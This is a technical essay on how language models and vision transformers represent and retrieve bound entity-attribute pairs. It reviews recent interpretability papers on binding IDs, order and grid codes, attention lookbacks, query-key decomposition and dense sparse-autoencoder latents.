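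In the experiment, different objects won in turn, which suggests an ordered scale. A code with seven orthogonal marks would not easily produce this result. If the model matched marks by their inner product, Box Z's match with each of the other six would start at zero and change at a constant rate along the line, so whichever rose fastest would win at every later step.

Dai and colleagues separated order from token position by putting filler of different lengths in front of the texts, which shifts every position but leaves the order unchanged. The direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. This also fits the earlier position test, in which Feng and Steinhardt moved tokens only after the model had computed their vectors, so any information about order was already in the vectors.

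The direction does not depend on a relation between the items either. When texts mentioned the same objects and boxes without putting anything into the boxes, the items' values on the direction were nearly as strongly correlated as before. The model thus appears to register the order in which a text mentions items and to use that order for binding when there is something to bind. Dai and colleagues found the direction in Llama, Qwen and Pythia models, but they analysed only the models' activity while processing the question, so they could not show how the models encode the order while processing the text.

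### A grid for entities and relations

Order alone is not enough when each entity has several attributes. If a text says where Sean was born and where he lives, his two cities need different marks. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied texts with three entities, each with four relations, or twelve attributes in all. They generated the texts from tables and had another language model rewrite them as short stories.

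Their models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, have residual streams of 4,096 dimensions. At layer 15, a regression with 2 to 5 components predicted almost perfectly which entity and which relation an attribute belonged to, numbered by order of introduction. The two main directions formed a grid, with entities along one and relations along the other. In the additive notation, the activity at an attribute is roughly

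$$Z_A = f'(a) + i\,u + j\,v$$

for entity $i$ and relation $j$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed directions. A conjunctive code would need twelve marks for this grid, and 10,000 for 100 entities and 100 relations, whereas the formula always has two directions. The cells would have to lie closer together, however, or cover a wider range.

Like simple binding IDs, the grid depends on separate tokens. If the marks of several attributes were added together in one vector, cells (1, 2) and (2, 1) would give $3u + 3v$, the same sum as cells (1, 1) and (2, 2).

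The regression alone is weak evidence for a grid, because it could recover the same numbers by weighting twelve unrelated directions. Dai and colleagues' causal test is more convincing. They sampled 10,000 points on the plane and, in 50 texts, moved attributes towards them while recording how strongly the model favoured each attribute as the answer. An attribute's score was highest in its own cell and fell smoothly with distance from the centre. Disturbing the activity along the grid's directions also greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing it along random directions had little or no effect.

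The questions had the form "like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", so the model had to infer the relation from Sean's example and apply it to Jose. When the researchers shifted the example's relation coordinate by one place, the answer moved towards Jose's attribute for the next relation.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the grid encodes only position by writing texts with four relations and varying which ones had similar meanings. In one version only the first differed from the rest, in another only the last did, and in a third the relations formed two pairs. Attributes with similar relations lay close together in the subspace, and the grouping changed with the meaning even though the order of mention stayed the same. The pattern was less clear in a random projection. The relation coordinate therefore encodes some meaning as well as order, though similar relations were always next to each other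 in these texts, which may have contributed to the grouping.

They also changed the order of attributes for the second and third entities but still numbered each relation by its position in the first entity's list. A regression trained on either the original or the altered texts and tested on the other still explained about 80% of the variance in these numbers. This suggests that the grid depends on where a relation was introduced and not only on where an attribute stands in its own list.

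Projections transferred less well between subject areas, and one that worked for cities did not always work for jobs or countries. Predictions improved after Dai and colleagues added a translation vector, the average difference between two subject areas for the same cell. But their formula uses a separate translation for each cell, so it moves each cell's average to the right place by construction. A single translation that worked for all twelve cells would be better evidence for a common grid.

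The code is still useful for reading a model's pairings. In texts that paired occupations with genders, Dai and colleagues identified the right entity with 95% accuracy when the pairing matched a stereotype and 94% when it contradicted one. In a dataset of real documents, they found the signal only where the text resembled their training examples.

### Marks for what is real, painted or believed

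The same entity can also have different attributes in different contexts, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Here the mark for the cup is not enough to choose a colour. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for a mark of the context itself in Qwen2.5, Pythia and Falcon3 models with about three billion parameters each. Their contexts included paintings, beliefs, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations.

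A sum of one vector for the entity and one for the context explained 92% to 95% of the variance in the average activity for each entity-context combination. The two parts were also close to orthogonal, so little remained for features specific to a combination such as "the cup in the painting".

Steele and colleagues tried to change which colour the model named by copying activity from one text to another along a few directions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B then named the painted colour.

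| Directions copied | Share of answers switched |
|---|---|
| One random direction | 0.58 |
| Average difference between the contexts | 0.58 |
| One learned direction | 0.88 |
| Two learned directions | 0.97 |
| Four learned directions | 1.00 |

The random direction already switches many answers, so the relevant effect is the margin above 0.58. Simple averages worked well for binding IDs but did no better than chance here, so the researchers had to train the directions for this purpose. A trained direction can control an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

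That is less likely because the directions transfer between contexts. Eight directions trained on one kind of context were applied to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of random directions and 1 is full control, they scored 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. Directions trained on paintings transferred less well.

If adding contexts made the marks interfere with each other, accuracy should fall as the number of contexts grows. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 0.85 and 0.95 for one to four contexts, with no steady decline. But four contexts is a small number, and Pythia performed at chance in this test, so its results provide no evidence about interference.

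Steele and colleagues also found that these bindings don't persist as a separate record. At a later mention of an object, its colours were only slightly easier to read from the model's activity than another object's, and the advantage disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The model presumably retrieves the colour from the original tokens when required.

### Tokens with more than one entity

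*Slot Machines* (2026) reports that single tokens contain information about several entities, most reliably the current and previous ones, whereas the basic account has one mark at each token. The current and previous entities have separate "slots" that use different directions. "Green" is therefore a different vector in each slot, so adding the two slots' contents into a single vector can still preserve which attribute belongs to which entity. The models in the study could make only limited use of the previous entity's slot. Newer frontier models can do tasks that these models could not, so they may bind in ways that none of these experiments have tested.

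A model also has to update its marks when a text says that Alice has moved. Oh and Demberg (2026) traced such updates to a small set of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. Order is probably only part of the mark. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that later research found that binding IDs combine at least three mechanisms, whose use varies with the context.

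*Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (Kobrosly, 2026) offers some evidence that not every relation can be reduced to a mark at each token. Kobrosly examined relations among three to six items in Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters and found a signature of these relations in the joint arrangement of all the items' vectors. In the two largest models, restoring this arrangement also restored correct answers, while shifting all the vectors by their average difference did almost nothing. However, a common shift should not change which marks match, so this result is compatible with additive marks that differ from token to token.

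### Binding vectors in images

Vision transformers must solve a somewhat different problem. If a single patch shows a whole green square, its vector can contain both the color and the shape without a mark linking them. But when an object covers many patches, the model needs some way to tell which patches belong together.

*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) describes each patch vector as a sum, $h = f + b$, where $f$ represents properties such as texture and shape, and $b$ indicates which other patches belong to the same object. Its probe projects two patch vectors into a subspace and takes the inner product of the projections, which should be large if the patches show the same object.

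In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained such a probe on images with two identical blobs, so that differences in colour or shape couldn't help it. They tested seven vision transformers trained in different ways. The probe usually worked better on whole blobs than on blobs with rotated or rearranged patches, but it was far above chance on both. It therefore relied partly on continuous outlines and partly on other cues, such as nearness. Certain attention heads responded to continuous outlines, and disabling five of them often reduced the probe's accuracy more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones. This links the heads to the binding information, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information for its own task.

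*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) studies vision models and casts doubt on the idea that $b$ works like an object's number. The probability that a probe groups two patches of the same object falls roughly exponentially as the distance between them grows, down to a floor above zero. A weaker part of the signal doesn't depend on distance, but it follows the object's class, so two dogs are easier to confuse than a dog and a chair. A language model's mark for Alice should link her to France wherever the two appear, whereas much of the apparent mark in vision models is information about which neighbouring patches fit together. In one type of vision model, the masked autoencoder, the signal was close to chance.

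### Few directions, reused from text to text

The marks in language models seem to reduce population sparsity only slightly. In experiments, a handful of directions was enough to read the marks and to change the model's answers. We can infer from the additive formula that each token needs only one mark, or two coordinates in a grid, however many pairs the text contains. Suppose a token has 100 active features out of a million and the marks add four more. With the constant set to 1, the decoding condition then requires about 950 dimensions instead of 920.

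But that inference goes beyond the experiments. A small subspace that controls the answer need not contain everything the model uses, and none of these studies counted active features as the number of pairs grew. The evidence from language models covers at most seven boxes or twelve attributes. With hundreds of pairs, the marks might lie too close together to tell apart, which would limit a graded code even if few features were active.

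Lifetime sparsity depends on how often a direction is active across many texts. The studies found that marks transfer between tasks and that directions for order appear in many kinds of text, even those without any relation to bind. A direction that the model reuses so widely is probably active on a large share of the tokens that mention things, as unit A was in the made-up table of eight units. We can only infer how often it is active in ordinary text, because the researchers used artificial texts full of entities and attributes.

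It is unclear what "active" means for a graded direction. Feng and Steinhardt could measure only differences between marks. Those differences are the same whether three entities have the values 0, 1 and 2 or 1, 2 and 3, but the direction is active for all three entities only in the second case. An SAE could also divide the scale into ranges and give each range its own latent. Each latent would then be active less often than the direction as a whole.

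The interventions don't measure how sparse the connections are. For a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, a full matrix that compares queries with keys has about 16.8 million entries. Comparing only four directions takes two matrices of 16,384 entries each, which together have about 0.2% as many entries, but all of them may be nonzero.

These marks are best described as a low-rank code with graded values, which is neither conjunctive nor maximally dense. The same marks work for people paired with countries and people paired with foods. A single direction can represent "mentioned later", and each step along it has a predictable effect. The code adds little to the activity at any one token but may be active at a great many tokens.

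## How does attention use the marks to find the bound attribute?

To use binding IDs, the model has to find the country whose mark matches Alice's.

Addition alone can't do this. Suppose that a computation scores each combination of an entity's mark $k$ and an attribute's mark $j$ by adding one number for each, $g(k) + h(j)$. With two pairs,

$$[g(0) + h(0)] + [g(1) + h(1)] = [g(0) + h(1)] + [g(1) + h(0)]$$

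The left side adds the scores of the two matching combinations, and the right side adds those of the two mismatches. The totals are always equal, so the matches can't both score higher than the mismatches. So although a model can store bindings by addition, it needs a nonlinear step to use them. Attention provides one because the score between a query and a key is an inner product, which multiplies their entries.

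### Four terms in the attention score

Suppose that the last token of the question has picked up Alice's vector, $f(e) + b(k)$, and the model compares it with a country's vector, $f'(a) + b'(j)$. If $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, and we leave out the constant factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$f(e)^\top M f'(a) + f(e)^\top M b'(j) + b(k)^\top M f'(a) + b(k)^\top M b'(j)$$

| Term | What it compares | What it can favour |
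|---|---|---|
| $f(e)^\top M f'(a)$ | Alice and France | A country that the model associates with Alice anyway |
| $f(e)^\top M b'(j)$ | Alice and "first attribute" | A fixed place in the order for anyone called Alice |
| $b(k)^\top M f'(a)$ | "First entity" and France | A fixed country for whoever comes first |
| $b(k)^\top M b'(j)$ | "First entity" and "first attribute" | The attribute with the same number as the entity |

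Only the term with two marks contains both $k$ and $j$, so only this term can depend on whether they match.

The other terms still affect the result. If a certain person was often linked with Thailand in the training data, the term that compares names with countries may favour Thailand even when the person is in France in the text. The model answers correctly only if the marks affect the scores more than such associations do. Content can also help by raising the scores of all the countries above those of other words, so the marks only have to distinguish between the countries.

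### How many marks fit in a few dimensions

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Let the marks be $n$ evenly spaced points on a circle, and let the term with two marks be

$$b(k)^\top M b'(j) = g \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (k-j)}{n}\right)$$

where the gain $g$ depends on the length of the marks and the size of the weights. All other terms are the same for every candidate. With three marks and a gain of 4, the right token scores 4 and the other two score $4\cos 120° = -2$. The right token then gets

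$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{4} + 2e^{-2}} \approx 99.5\%$$

of the attention. With twenty marks and the same gain, the nearest neighbours are only 18 degrees away and score about 3.8. Each of them gets about 82% as much attention as the right token, whose own share is only 24%.

| Marks | Dimensions | Gain | Attention on the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 on a circle | 2 | 4 | 99.5% |
| 20 on a circle | 2 | 4 | 24% |
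| 20 on a circle | 2 | 123 | 99.5% |
| 20 orthogonal | 20 | 4 | 74% |
| 20 orthogonal | 20 | 8 | 99.4% |

Marks in a small subspace therefore stay distinct only if there are few of them or the gain is high. On a circle with many marks, doubling their number requires about four times the gain to keep them equally distinct. A high gain doesn't correct errors in the marks. With twenty marks, an error of more than 9 degrees brings a mark closer to a neighbour's position than to its own, and raising the gain then concentrates attention on the wrong token. With three marks, the error would have to exceed 60 degrees.

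Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found crowding of this kind in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. They gave the model a list of objects, then a shuffled copy with one object missing, and it had to name the missing object. One attention head in the model copies words from the text, and several earlier heads produce signals that reduce its attention to words it should skip. When Merullo and colleagues split each earlier head's output matrix into 64 components, one or two components usually carried most of this signal.

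They then set three such components by hand and recorded which object the copying head attended to. Different regions of this three-dimensional space selected different places in the list. Each additional object took up a wedge of the space, and with around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and started to break up.

Setting the components to a region that suited the correct answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy for four. So the failures came partly from the components not being at the best point in the space, and not only from a lack of room. GPT-2 small is also very small by current standards, and this task involves places in a list but no pairs.

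### Pointers and addresses

The four terms apply only if the mark has already reached the token that does the comparing. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how the mark gets there in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In the paper's stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must then answer what one of them believes a container holds.

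Attention finds the bound attribute through a process called a lookback. The model copies the same mark to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token, called the address, sits next to information that may be useful later, called the payload. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. The pointer becomes part of a query and the address becomes part of a key. When they match, attention copies the payload to the later token. In the expansion above, $b(k)$ is the pointer and $b'(j)$ is the address.

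The model answers these questions with two lookbacks in a row:

| Layers | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Keeps marks for order at the characters' and containers' tokens |
| 33–38 | Keeps copies of those marks at the drink's token, next to the drink's own mark |
| By 34 | Moves the marks of the character and container in the question to the last token |
| 34–52 | Keeps the mark of the matching drink, such as "first drink", at the last token |
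| 52–56 | Uses this mark to fetch the drink itself |

So for many layers the last token contains something like "first drink" instead of "beer". Prakash and colleagues showed this with two stories, one whose answer was coffee, the second drink, and one whose answer was tea, the first drink. They copied the last token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was the first drink in the coffee story but not the correct answer in either story. The copied vector would have this effect if it pointed to the first drink, but not if it contained the word "tea".

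They also swapped the marks at the characters' and containers' tokens. This left the answer unchanged, because the pointer and the address both changed and still matched. When they kept the drinks' vectors fixed, only the pointer changed, and the model named the other drink. The first result agrees with the earlier finding that swapping the marks of both entities and attributes restores the original answers.

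Another lookback occurs when the story says that one character can see the other. Between layers 24 and 31, changing only the sentence about who sees whom or only the question's tokens had no effect. Changing both had an effect, as one would expect if a pointer has to match an address.

The query in these stories can contain two marks, one for the character and one for the container. Adding two match scores in the exponent multiplies their effects on the attention weight:

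$$e^{s_{\text{character}} + s_{\text{container}}} = e^{s_{\text{character}}} \cdot e^{s_{\text{container}}}$$

If each match adds 4 to the score, a token that matches both marks gets about 55 times as much weight as a token that matches only one. Attention can thus select a combination that has no feature of its own. This may help explain how a grid of marks for entities and relations can work without a separate direction for every cell.

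The experiments are convincing evidence for pointers, but each story has only two characters and two objects, so crowding among the marks would be hard to detect. Prakash and colleagues also used only stories the model got right, and their tests on BigToM, a more varied set of stories, are preliminary.

Oh and Demberg conclude that when a text later says two objects have changed places, the models they studied leave the marks at the original tokens unchanged and use the information about the swap to redirect the pointer when they retrieve an answer. Gemma and Llama models both do this, but they divide the work between attention heads differently.

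### Three ways to retrieve a bound item

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested whether marks for order still work in texts with up to twenty groups of bound items. They compared three possible mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism looks for the group with the right place in the order.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the entity named in the question.
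- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer's own token.

On an ordinary question, all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used pairs of texts like these:

| | Original text | Counterfactual text |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
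| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The experiment replaced the last token's vector in the original text with the one from the counterfactual text, at the last layer before the model fetches its answer. If the vector contains "second group", the model should answer "jam". If it contains "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". If the vector contains nothing relevant, the answer should still be "tea".

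The lexical mechanism requires an additional part in the attribute's vector. Let $c(e')$ be a copy of the identity of the entity in the attribute's group. The attention score then includes the term

$$f(e)^\top M c(e')$$

which can be largest when $e'$ is the entity in the question. This works for "What does Tim love?", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and can receive a copy of his identity. It does not work for "Who loves tea?", since attention in these models only looks backwards and Tim's token can't contain anything about tea. The reflexive mechanism solves this problem. The model copies a pointer to Tim to the token "tea" in the text, from there to "tea" in the question, and finally to the last token, which uses it to find Tim.

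A reflexive pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself, because both lead to "pie" in the example. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the counterfactual text with "cod", which did not occur in the original. Copying the vector at the layer before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but copying it one layer later did. The earlier vector therefore contained a pointer that had nothing to refer to in the original text.

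The tests covered nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine were tested on two tasks, and two of them on all ten. In Gemma-2-2b with twenty groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all the answers when it pointed to the first or last groups, but only about 20% when it pointed to middle groups. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, as one would expect from crowded marks. Others followed the lexical or reflexive mechanism.

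The circle is too simple to explain why the middle groups do worse than those at the ends. Part of the reason may be that the marks lie along a line, where the first and last have neighbours on only one side. A linear classifier also had more trouble telling the middle groups apart, and its accuracy fell as the number of groups grew.

A text with more groups is also longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler to the shorter ones to make all the texts equally long. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma-2-2b had almost no usable positional signal for the first half of the groups, except for the first one, and the lexical mechanism also became weaker.

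They then predicted how strongly the model favours each group $i$ by adding the three mechanisms:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups selected by the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms. The positional part is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position, and the other two parts each add weight to a single group. The table compares the predicted probabilities with those of Gemma-2-2b on a task with three items per group. A value of 1 means the two sets of probabilities are identical.

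| Prediction | Answer is first in its group | Answer is second | Answer is third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| With a single sharp peak for position | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without the positional part | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical part | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive part | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Only a single sharp peak for position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
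| The same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula reaches an average of 0.95, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe as 95% agreement. They averaged the model's probabilities over 150 interventions for each combination of positions, so this figure is not the share of individual answers the formula predicts. Giving every group the same probability already scores about 0.5, so the comparisons between rows are more informative. An exact position on its own does worse than equal probabilities, and a blurred position works better than a sharp one.

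The formula fits well, but it also simplifies by adding the three mechanisms as if they were independent. The lexical signal was stronger when it pointed close to the positional one and weaker when it pointed close to the reflexive one.

Earlier evidence that order is the main mark came from texts with few items, where the positional mechanism works well. In longer lists, the order marks don't seem precise enough to use alone. The models also use other signals, which identify a particular word and produce a sharp peak. In the Qwen models, the positional mechanism became stronger with model size, so the balance could be different in larger models.

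### Splitting queries and keys into parts

If attention uses both order and identity, we should be able to find a separate part of the query and key vectors for each. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this. The method requires no training and, unlike methods that attribute attention scores to SAE features, it doesn't need an existing dictionary.

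To isolate the marks for order, for example, one takes a query $q$ and two keys. The order in the key $k^+$ matches the query and the order in $k^-$ does not. If the keys are otherwise the same, we can write them as $k^+ = s^+ + r$ and $k^- = s^- + r$, where $r$ is everything unrelated to order. The method averages the products of queries and keys over many examples and takes the difference:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q (k^+)^\top\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q (k^-)^\top\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[q (s^+ - s^-)^\top\big]$$

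The unrelated part $r$ cancels out. In real texts the two keys come from different tokens, so the unrelated parts cancel only on average.

A singular value decomposition then splits $\Delta C$ into pairs of directions, each with one for queries and one for keys. Lee and colleagues count the pairs needed to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size. This count, the rank, is the number of dimensions the head uses for the comparison.

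The first test of the method used a single small attention head that had to find one of 16 items. Each item had two hidden variables with $r_1$ and $r_2$ dimensions, and the head's queries and keys had 8 or 16 dimensions. As long as $r_1 + r_2$ was smaller than the dimension of the queries and keys, the method recovered the correct rank of both variables. Swapping both recovered parts of the right item's key with those of another item's key moved all the attention to the other item.

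When the two variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in shared dimensions, which is superposition in queries and keys. The parts then interfered with each other, and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. Yet most of these heads still picked the right item 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is possible because of the softmax, since moderate interference does no harm if the right item still has the highest score.

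They then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B and found binding subspaces in both. For Llama, they used 3,000 texts, each describing nine objects put into nine boxes, with a question about where one object was. They selected nine attention heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time (chance is 11%). In these heads, order usually took up two or three dimensions and object identity took up nine or ten. Each head has 128 dimensions for queries and keys, so order and identity together use about a tenth of them.

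The ranks levelled off as Lee and colleagues included more objects. If each word had its own direction, the rank should have kept growing. Nine or ten dimensions can't hold an orthogonal direction for every word in the vocabulary, so different words presumably share them. Two words with similar directions could be confused, but this matters only when both appear in the same text.

The head uses both the order part and the identity part of the keys. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order part between the keys of the correct box and another box, some of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping the identity part had a similar effect, and swapping both moved most of the attention. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers had not used the objects in these questions to find the order subspace.

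It is less clear how much of the attention score these dimensions explain. Since the score is linear in the query, one can divide it exactly into a part from order, a part from identity and a remainder:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{order}} + \ell_{\text{lexical}} + \ell_{\text{rest}}$$

Lee and colleagues do this for one example text and report no average share. In the example, identity contributed more than order, but part of the score remained unexplained. If the two subspaces overlap, the shares also depend on which part the researchers remove first. The method finds only features the researchers have already defined, so the unexplained part could include other binding signals, such as reflexive pointers.

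The same approach separates content from binding. Some heads attend to all the items in the category the query asks for, such as fruits or countries. Lee and colleagues found that, for each of five categories, the comparison relied on a single dimension. Swapping these dimensions moved much, but not all, of the attention to items of another category.

### Concentrated attention from shared dimensions

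Attention can be very sparse even if the comparison that produces it is not. In the illustration with three marks, 99.5% of the attention falls on one token. Yet the marks have the coordinates $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$, so five of the six numbers are nonzero and no coordinate is specific to one mark. The softmax turns graded differences between the scores into a large difference in attention. Attention that selects one token is therefore not evidence that the query and key features are sparse.

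Shared dimensions also don't imply that many features are active at once. The heads in Llama compare order and identity in about a dozen dimensions, regardless of which entities the text mentions. Adding pairs makes a graded code harder to read, as the middle groups show, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of features active at each token.

However, low-rank weights can still be dense. Attention can use few dimensions to find a bound attribute, but these experiments don't show whether it could do so with few connections.

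## Do binding signals appear as dense latents in sparse autoencoders?

If a language model uses the same few directions for binding in every text, those directions should be active on a large share of tokens. Most latents in SAEs trained on ordinary text respond to something fairly rare, but some are active this often, on 10% to 50% of all tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the text they respond to, and researchers disagree about whether they come from the language model or from how SAEs are trained.

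### Why training allows dense latents

Many SAEs have a sparsity penalty that counts active latents. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, the average number of active latents per token is

$$\sum_i p_i$$

A latent that is active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to this sum, as much as 500 latents each active on one token in 1,000. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that such a penalty controls only the average frequency, not how it is spread across latents. Training therefore keeps a dense latent whenever it reduces the reconstruction error enough. The same applies to SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries.

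They tried a penalty that grows faster for frequent latents, which has the form

$$\sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a latent that is active on half of all tokens costs 3. Fifty latents that each take over a fiftieth of its activity cost only 0.55 in total, although the ordinary penalty is 0.5 in both cases. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty eliminated nearly all dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

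But Smith and colleagues were unsure whether this was an improvement, because the penalty might split each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. A commenter on their post added that dense latents might be the basis directions of a subspace that the model uses all the time, in which case splitting them would hide the model's features. One of the researchers replied that something like this was plausible. So a model may have dense signals even if an SAE trained on it has no dense latents.

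Some SAEs have dense latents for reasons unrelated to binding. An SAE that can use a large number $k$ of latents at once can reconstruct activations well by using the same $k$ high-variance directions for every token. In GPT-2 small, whose activations have only 768 dimensions, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports solutions with many dense latents starting at around $k = 256$, and especially at $k = 512$. These latents also seemed less interpretable.

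### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents depend on something in the model. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace that its dense latents span. When they set the model's activity in that subspace to zero and trained a new SAE on what remained, the new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The results were the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 entries.

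If the training method produced dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have formed them along other directions. Longer training did not remove the dense latents either, and their number settled within about the first 100,000 steps. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that SAEs with different random starting values find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. The subspace is therefore more likely than any single dense latent to reflect something real in the model.

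The control is imperfect because the two subspaces may differ in more than density. A subspace active on so many tokens probably accounts for more of the variance, so removing it changes the data more. The test also can't rule out that many sparse features overlap in the same few directions. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

The principal-component explanation accounts for only a few of Gemma's dense latents. Sun and colleagues found one pair of latents that reconstructs most of the direction of greatest variance, but the other dense latents had little of their length in the top five such directions. The researchers sorted some of the rest into five further kinds:

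| Kind of dense latent | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | Possibly the current topic or main idea of a passage |
| Nullspace | In some cases, how uncertain the model is about the next token |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |

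Altogether, they explained less than half of the dense latents. Position latents probably measure something different from the order signals that language models use in binding, though the two may look alike. In the experiments with objects in boxes, adding filler before the text hardly affected the order direction, but it should strongly affect a latent that measures distance from the start of the input.

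Sun and colleagues ran the removal test on layer 25, Gemma 2 2B's last layer, and did not repeat it in the middle layers, where the context-binding latents are. This also limits what the test can show about binding, because the middle layers have a largely different dense subspace. In layer 25, many dense latents help to choose the next token. In a published SAE for that layer, 40% of the dense latents were nullspace latents and 20% were alphabet latents.

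Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) also found interpretable dense features in a cross-layer transcoder, a model that uses sparse features to reproduce a network's computations instead of its activations. These dense features appeared even though the transcoder had 30 million features, which one might expect to be enough to split them into rarer ones. Anthropic found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features. The interpretations include content words, newlines, commas and likely ends of sentences, but none involves which attribute belongs to which entity.

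### Two opposed latents for one line

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This follows from the fact that SAE activations can't be negative. Suppose that a model uses a direction $v$ for a quantity $c$ that can be positive or negative. A single latent can represent only one sign, so the SAE uses two:

$$c\,v = \mathrm{ReLU}(c)\,v + \mathrm{ReLU}(-c)\,(-v)$$

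When $c = 2$, the first latent has the value 2 and the second is off. When $c = -2$, the values are swapped. The two latents are never active together, so the line adds at most one active latent to any token.

This also explains how a signal present on every token can produce latents with densities well below 100%. If $c$ is positive as often as it is negative, each latent is active on half of tokens. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which Sun and colleagues used for most of their analysis, also set activations below a learned threshold to zero. If $c$ follows a standard normal distribution, a threshold of 0.5 leaves each latent active on 31% of tokens, and a threshold of 1 on 16%.

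To find such pairs, Sun and colleagues compared each latent with every other. They multiplied the cosine similarity of the two latents' input weights by that of their output weights and kept each latent's highest result. Exact opposites score $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$. Identical latents would too, but the researchers found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, particularly those active on more than 30% of tokens. The researchers found the same trend in GPT-2 and in SAEs of a different type.

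The dense features in Anthropic's transcoder did not form opposed pairs. The closest to a complementary pair, one feature for words unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible sentence ends, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This is consistent with finding opposed pairs elsewhere, because a transcoder represents what a computation adds to the activity, and two opposite inputs need not have opposite effects.

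An SAE could easily represent a graded binding mark with a pair of opposed latents. If the mark is a position on a line that represents order of mention, one latent might respond to items mentioned earlier than average and the other to items mentioned later. The SAE's bias determines where zero lies on the line. If all the values were on one side of zero, a single latent could represent them and would be active wherever the mark was present.

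### Latents that follow the current topic

The context-binding latents are the most plausible candidates for a binding signal in Gemma. They stay active over long stretches of text, and their apparent meaning changes from text to text. In one text, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about casinos, while its opposite was active on a passage about looking for a buyer. In another text, the same two were active on healthcare and on a press conference. The active latent in a pair often switched when the main topic or entity changed.

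Sun and colleagues asked a language model to describe what the first of these latents responds to. The descriptions were often specific when all the examples came from one text, such as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet, but became vague when the examples came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". The researchers suggest that these latents may act like registers, which store whatever concept is currently active instead of one fixed concept.

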